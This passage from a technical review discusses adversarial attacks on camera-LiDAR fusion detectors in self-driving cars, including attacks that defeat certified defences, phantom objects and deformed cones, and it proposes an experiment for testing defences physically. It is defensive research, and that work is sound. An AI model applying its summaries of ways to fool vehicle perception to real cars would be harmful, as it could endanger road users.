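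A certificate can also mislead anyone who takes it to mean that the input is clean. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi and colleagues designed to break certified defences. It makes changes larger than the certified bound, chosen so that the network gives a wrong answer and the defence certifies it. The proof remains correct because the images around the altered one get the same wrong answer.

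### Attacks designed after the defence

Most defences for fused detectors have no proof of robustness, so the evidence for them comes from the attacks that researchers tried. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner set out what such a test needs. The attacker should design the attack after the defence is complete, use everything known about the defence, and be limited only by the stated threat model. If the defenders then change the defence, it has to be tested again.

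They also recommend running many attacks and keeping the most harmful one for each image. Suppose one attack fools a detector on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. Reporting either attack alone gives a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image succeeds every time.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though each had been published with some attempt at an adaptive test. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that such tests cannot be automated. An off-the-shelf PGD attack on a new fusion layer is therefore only a first test, even with full access to the weights.

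The gated fusion layer that Yang, Lin and colleagues tested on kitchen videos lost most of its protection once the attack took the gate into account. *PBCAT* describes a similar result for camera-only person detectors, where defences that clean the image or filter out unusual features all failed against adaptive texture attacks. Adversarial training kept some of its effect.

Adapting a physical attack to a defence means optimising a new object against the defended detector and then building it, which takes money and days of work. Reusing the object made for the undefended detector is cheaper, but it makes the defence look better than it is.

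### How well physical attacks survive the road

The points so far favour the attacker, but $P$ excludes much that digital attacks allow, and built objects often work less well than their simulated versions.

Li, Xiang and colleagues found their object less effective when printed than in simulation, mainly because printer inks cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. Viewpoint also limits physical attacks. The road patch of Cheng and colleagues worked only at close range, and the infrared patch of Wei, Huang and colleagues weakened when the wearer turned.

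Distance can also help the attacker. In simulation, the object in *SABER* succeeded against 37% of vehicles within 20 metres of the car, 78% of those from 20 to 40 metres away, and 93% of those from 40 to 60 metres. The lower success rate at close range is partly reassuring, because a detector that misses a vehicle at 50 metres may still find it at 20. Twenty metres is roughly the braking distance from 42 miles per hour, scaling from the 7 metres that Cao and colleagues give for 25 miles per hour.

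Keeping detections in memory across frames generally makes it harder for an attacker to hide an object and easier to create a false one. Suppose an attack hides an object in 90% of frames and the software keeps every object it has detected once. If frames were independent, the object would stay hidden through 20 frames only 12% of the time. A false object that appears in just 10% of frames would show up at least once 88% of the time. Frames from a single approach to an object are far from independent, so the real effect is smaller.

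Tests on complete systems support some of this, at least for cameras and traffic signs. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Ningfei Wang, Yunpeng Luo and colleagues (2023) tested earlier stop-sign attacks on a full driving pipeline. None of the representative attacks they tried caused a traffic violation. They then designed an attack that accounted for the car's motion and the rest of the software, and the violation rate rose by around 70%.

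Largely the same group tested commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025). Some published attacks succeeded 100% of the time against one function of one system, but success across systems was much lower than the original papers suggest. The researchers attribute much of this gap to the software's memory of signs it has already recognised.

These results give strong reason not to treat a per-frame success rate as a crash rate, but they are weaker evidence that attacks on fused detectors would fail. Neither study involved LiDAR, and the first also showed that an attacker who models the whole system recovers much of the lost effect. In simulation, the altered cone of Cao and colleagues caused a car running Apollo's complete driving software to crash in all 100 runs. Tracking and planning did not prevent those crashes, although the sensor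 data were rendered.

A stationary object on the road also deceives the sensors in every frame, including the earlier frames a detector still uses. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvMTO* that BEVFusion combines the current LiDAR sweep with nine earlier ones, and DeepInteraction with ten. Altering only the current sweep leaves evidence of the object in the older ones. They therefore render an adversarial traffic cone into each sweep separately, from the LiDAR's position at that moment. How they constructed the earlier sweeps affected both how well the detectors found an ordinary cone and how strong the attack appeared. A simulation that ignores earlier sweeps can therefore give misleading results for attacks as well as defences.

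*Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) checked whether simulated attacks carry over to real LiDAR recordings, and concluded that simulation can substitute for physical tests of whether an attack is possible. This is more plausible for LiDAR, where shape and reflectivity determine most of the signal, than for a camera, where ink, weather and exposure all matter. The result does not show whether a defence that works in simulation still works on the road.

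### Checks outside the detector

A car's software can also use separate rules to check the sensor data and the detector's output. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* recommends several such measures, including a reliability estimate for each sensor, a check that the sensors agree, and a safe fallback for when one degrades badly.

Checks that the camera and LiDAR agree miss the same attacks as an odd-one-out fusion layer, because a frustum attack or a deformed object does not make the two sensors contradict each other. Khan and colleagues describe another such attack, in which an infrared laser aimed at the camera and false LiDAR points together create one phantom object. They demonstrated it only in a digital simulation, but it shows that designers of these checks have to assume an attacker who can coordinate attacks on both sensors.

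A rule outside the network can still slow the car down when two sensors conflict, without having to determine which one is right. A fusion layer has to produce boxes even then, and it may rely on the wrong sensor. The drawback of the rule is false alarms. If a check runs ten times a second and wrongly reports a conflict in one frame out of 1,000, it will do so 36 times an hour. Requiring a conflict in several consecutive frames reduces the number of false alarms, but at 15 metres per second the car travels 1.5 metres during each tenth of a second of delay.

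Physical checks test whether the data fit the way solid objects block laser beams. Suppose a LiDAR 1.8 metres above the road records a car 1.5 metres high, 10 metres ahead. The beam that just clears the car's roof reaches the road 60 metres from the LiDAR, so a real car would block any road points along that line between itself and the 60-metre mark. If road points appear there, the laser passed through the "car", which is probably false. CARLO and ShadowCatcher use this idea, but the frustum attack still evaded them. One possible reason is that a false car placed behind a real one lies in the real car's shadow, where missing points are normal.

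The deformed cone passes every check of this kind because it is a real object and both sensors record it accurately, but the network fails to recognise it. A simpler rule might still catch it, which is to brake whenever LiDAR points rise above the road in the car's path. A cone one metre high returns such points even when the network doesn't recognise it. Under the same rule, the car would also brake for spray, a drifting plastic bag or false points added by a laser. The rule therefore trades vulnerability to disappearance attacks for vulnerability to false-object attacks, much as trusting either sensor alone does.

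Checks that compare each frame with earlier ones can miss a patch or object that was there from the start. Khan and colleagues list the field's weaknesses as including short-term evaluation and a lack of defences that consider whether sensors agree. Short-term evaluation makes it hard to say how well frame-comparison checks would work over a long drive.

In principle, robust fusion and outside checks can each handle attacks that the other misses. Adversarial training can teach a network to recognise an odd-looking cone that breaks no consistency rule, and a rule about shadows applies to laser attacks that were not included in the training. An attacker facing both defences would have to fool the network without breaking the rules, using one object. Finding out whether this is much harder would require an adaptive test that attacks both together.

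### Defended detectors and built objects

The table lists the main tests of defences for fused detectors.

| Defence | What the test attack altered | New attack for each defended model? | Built object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSSN, LEL and adversarial training on AVOD (Park and colleagues) | Image file | Not stated | No |
| Odd-one-out network (Yang, Lin and colleagues) | One input file | Yes | No |
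| Adversarial training of YOLOv4 and AVOD (Wang and colleagues) | Image and point files | Yes | No |
| Adversarial training and denoising in MMF (Tu, Li and colleagues) | Rendered object on a roof | Not stated | No |
| Retraining of Autoware's camera detector (Cao and colleagues) | Rendered bench | Not stated | No |
| Adversarial training, visible and infrared (Wei, Huang and colleagues) | Simulated patch | Not stated | No |

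As of autumn 2026, no published work seems to have tested an adversarially trained or robust-fusion camera-LiDAR detector against a physically built adversarial object. Two recent papers come close. *AdvMTO* attacks fusion detectors with a cone that is consistent across both sensors, but the cone is rendered and the detectors have no defence. *SABER* includes an adversarially trained detector and a printed object, but it does not test them together, and neither involves LiDAR at detection time.

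The physical part of *SABER* also shows how hard such tests are to set up. Li, Xiang and colleagues had no car with six synchronised cameras, so they moved one stereo camera through six positions marked on the ground, and the scene had to stay still between pictures. They printed only the texture, because an optimised shape is harder to make, and they report examples of failures without a success rate. *OBJVanish* (2025) used better equipment: a stationary vehicle with a 128-beam LiDAR at a test site. One of five volunteers carried an adversarial object towards the vehicle, in ten poses. But the attack targeted detectors that use only LiDAR.

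The shortage goes beyond fusion. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri reviewed 237 papers in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*. They classed 115 as work on defences, and only 33 of those dealt specifically with autonomous systems. They note that the weaknesses of such systems rarely show up in tests that are static, digital or limited to perception.

### A test that would settle the matter

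The experiment would start with four versions of one modern fusion detector: one with ordinary training, one trained on random objects, one adversarially trained on rendered objects, and one with a fusion layer meant to exclude an altered sensor. Each version would need several training runs, because undefended versions of MMF that differed only in a fusion setting varied in vulnerability by about 25 percentage points.

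For each version, the attackers would optimise a new object with full knowledge of the defence, then build it at full size. They would need to test at least one kind of object that the training did not include, such as a long roof load for a detector trained on compact ones. They would also need an ordinary object and a randomly deformed one of the same size as controls, because a detector that misses an adversarial cone, for example, might simply be poor at detecting cones.

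A car with a synchronised camera and LiDAR would then drive towards each object at different speeds and angles and in different light. Each complete approach would count as one trial, since frames from the same approach resemble each other. An approach would count as a failure if the software had not reported the object by the last point at which the car could still stop in time. Stretches of the same drives without an obstacle would show how often each version brakes unnecessarily.

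About 30 approaches to each detector would usually be enough to show a difference between an ordinary detector and a defended one, if the attack succeeded in half of the approaches to the first and 15% of those to the second. Proving that a defence is safe takes more approaches, because even a hundred without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of 3%.

If new physical objects fooled the adversarially trained detector about as rarely as rendered ones do, that would show that training in simulation also protects against physical attacks. If they fooled it nearly as often as they fool the ordinary detector, its high scores would have come from the choice of $S$. Physical objects might also rarely fool even the ordinary detector once the car is moving, in which case the defences would address an attack that works mainly on digital data.
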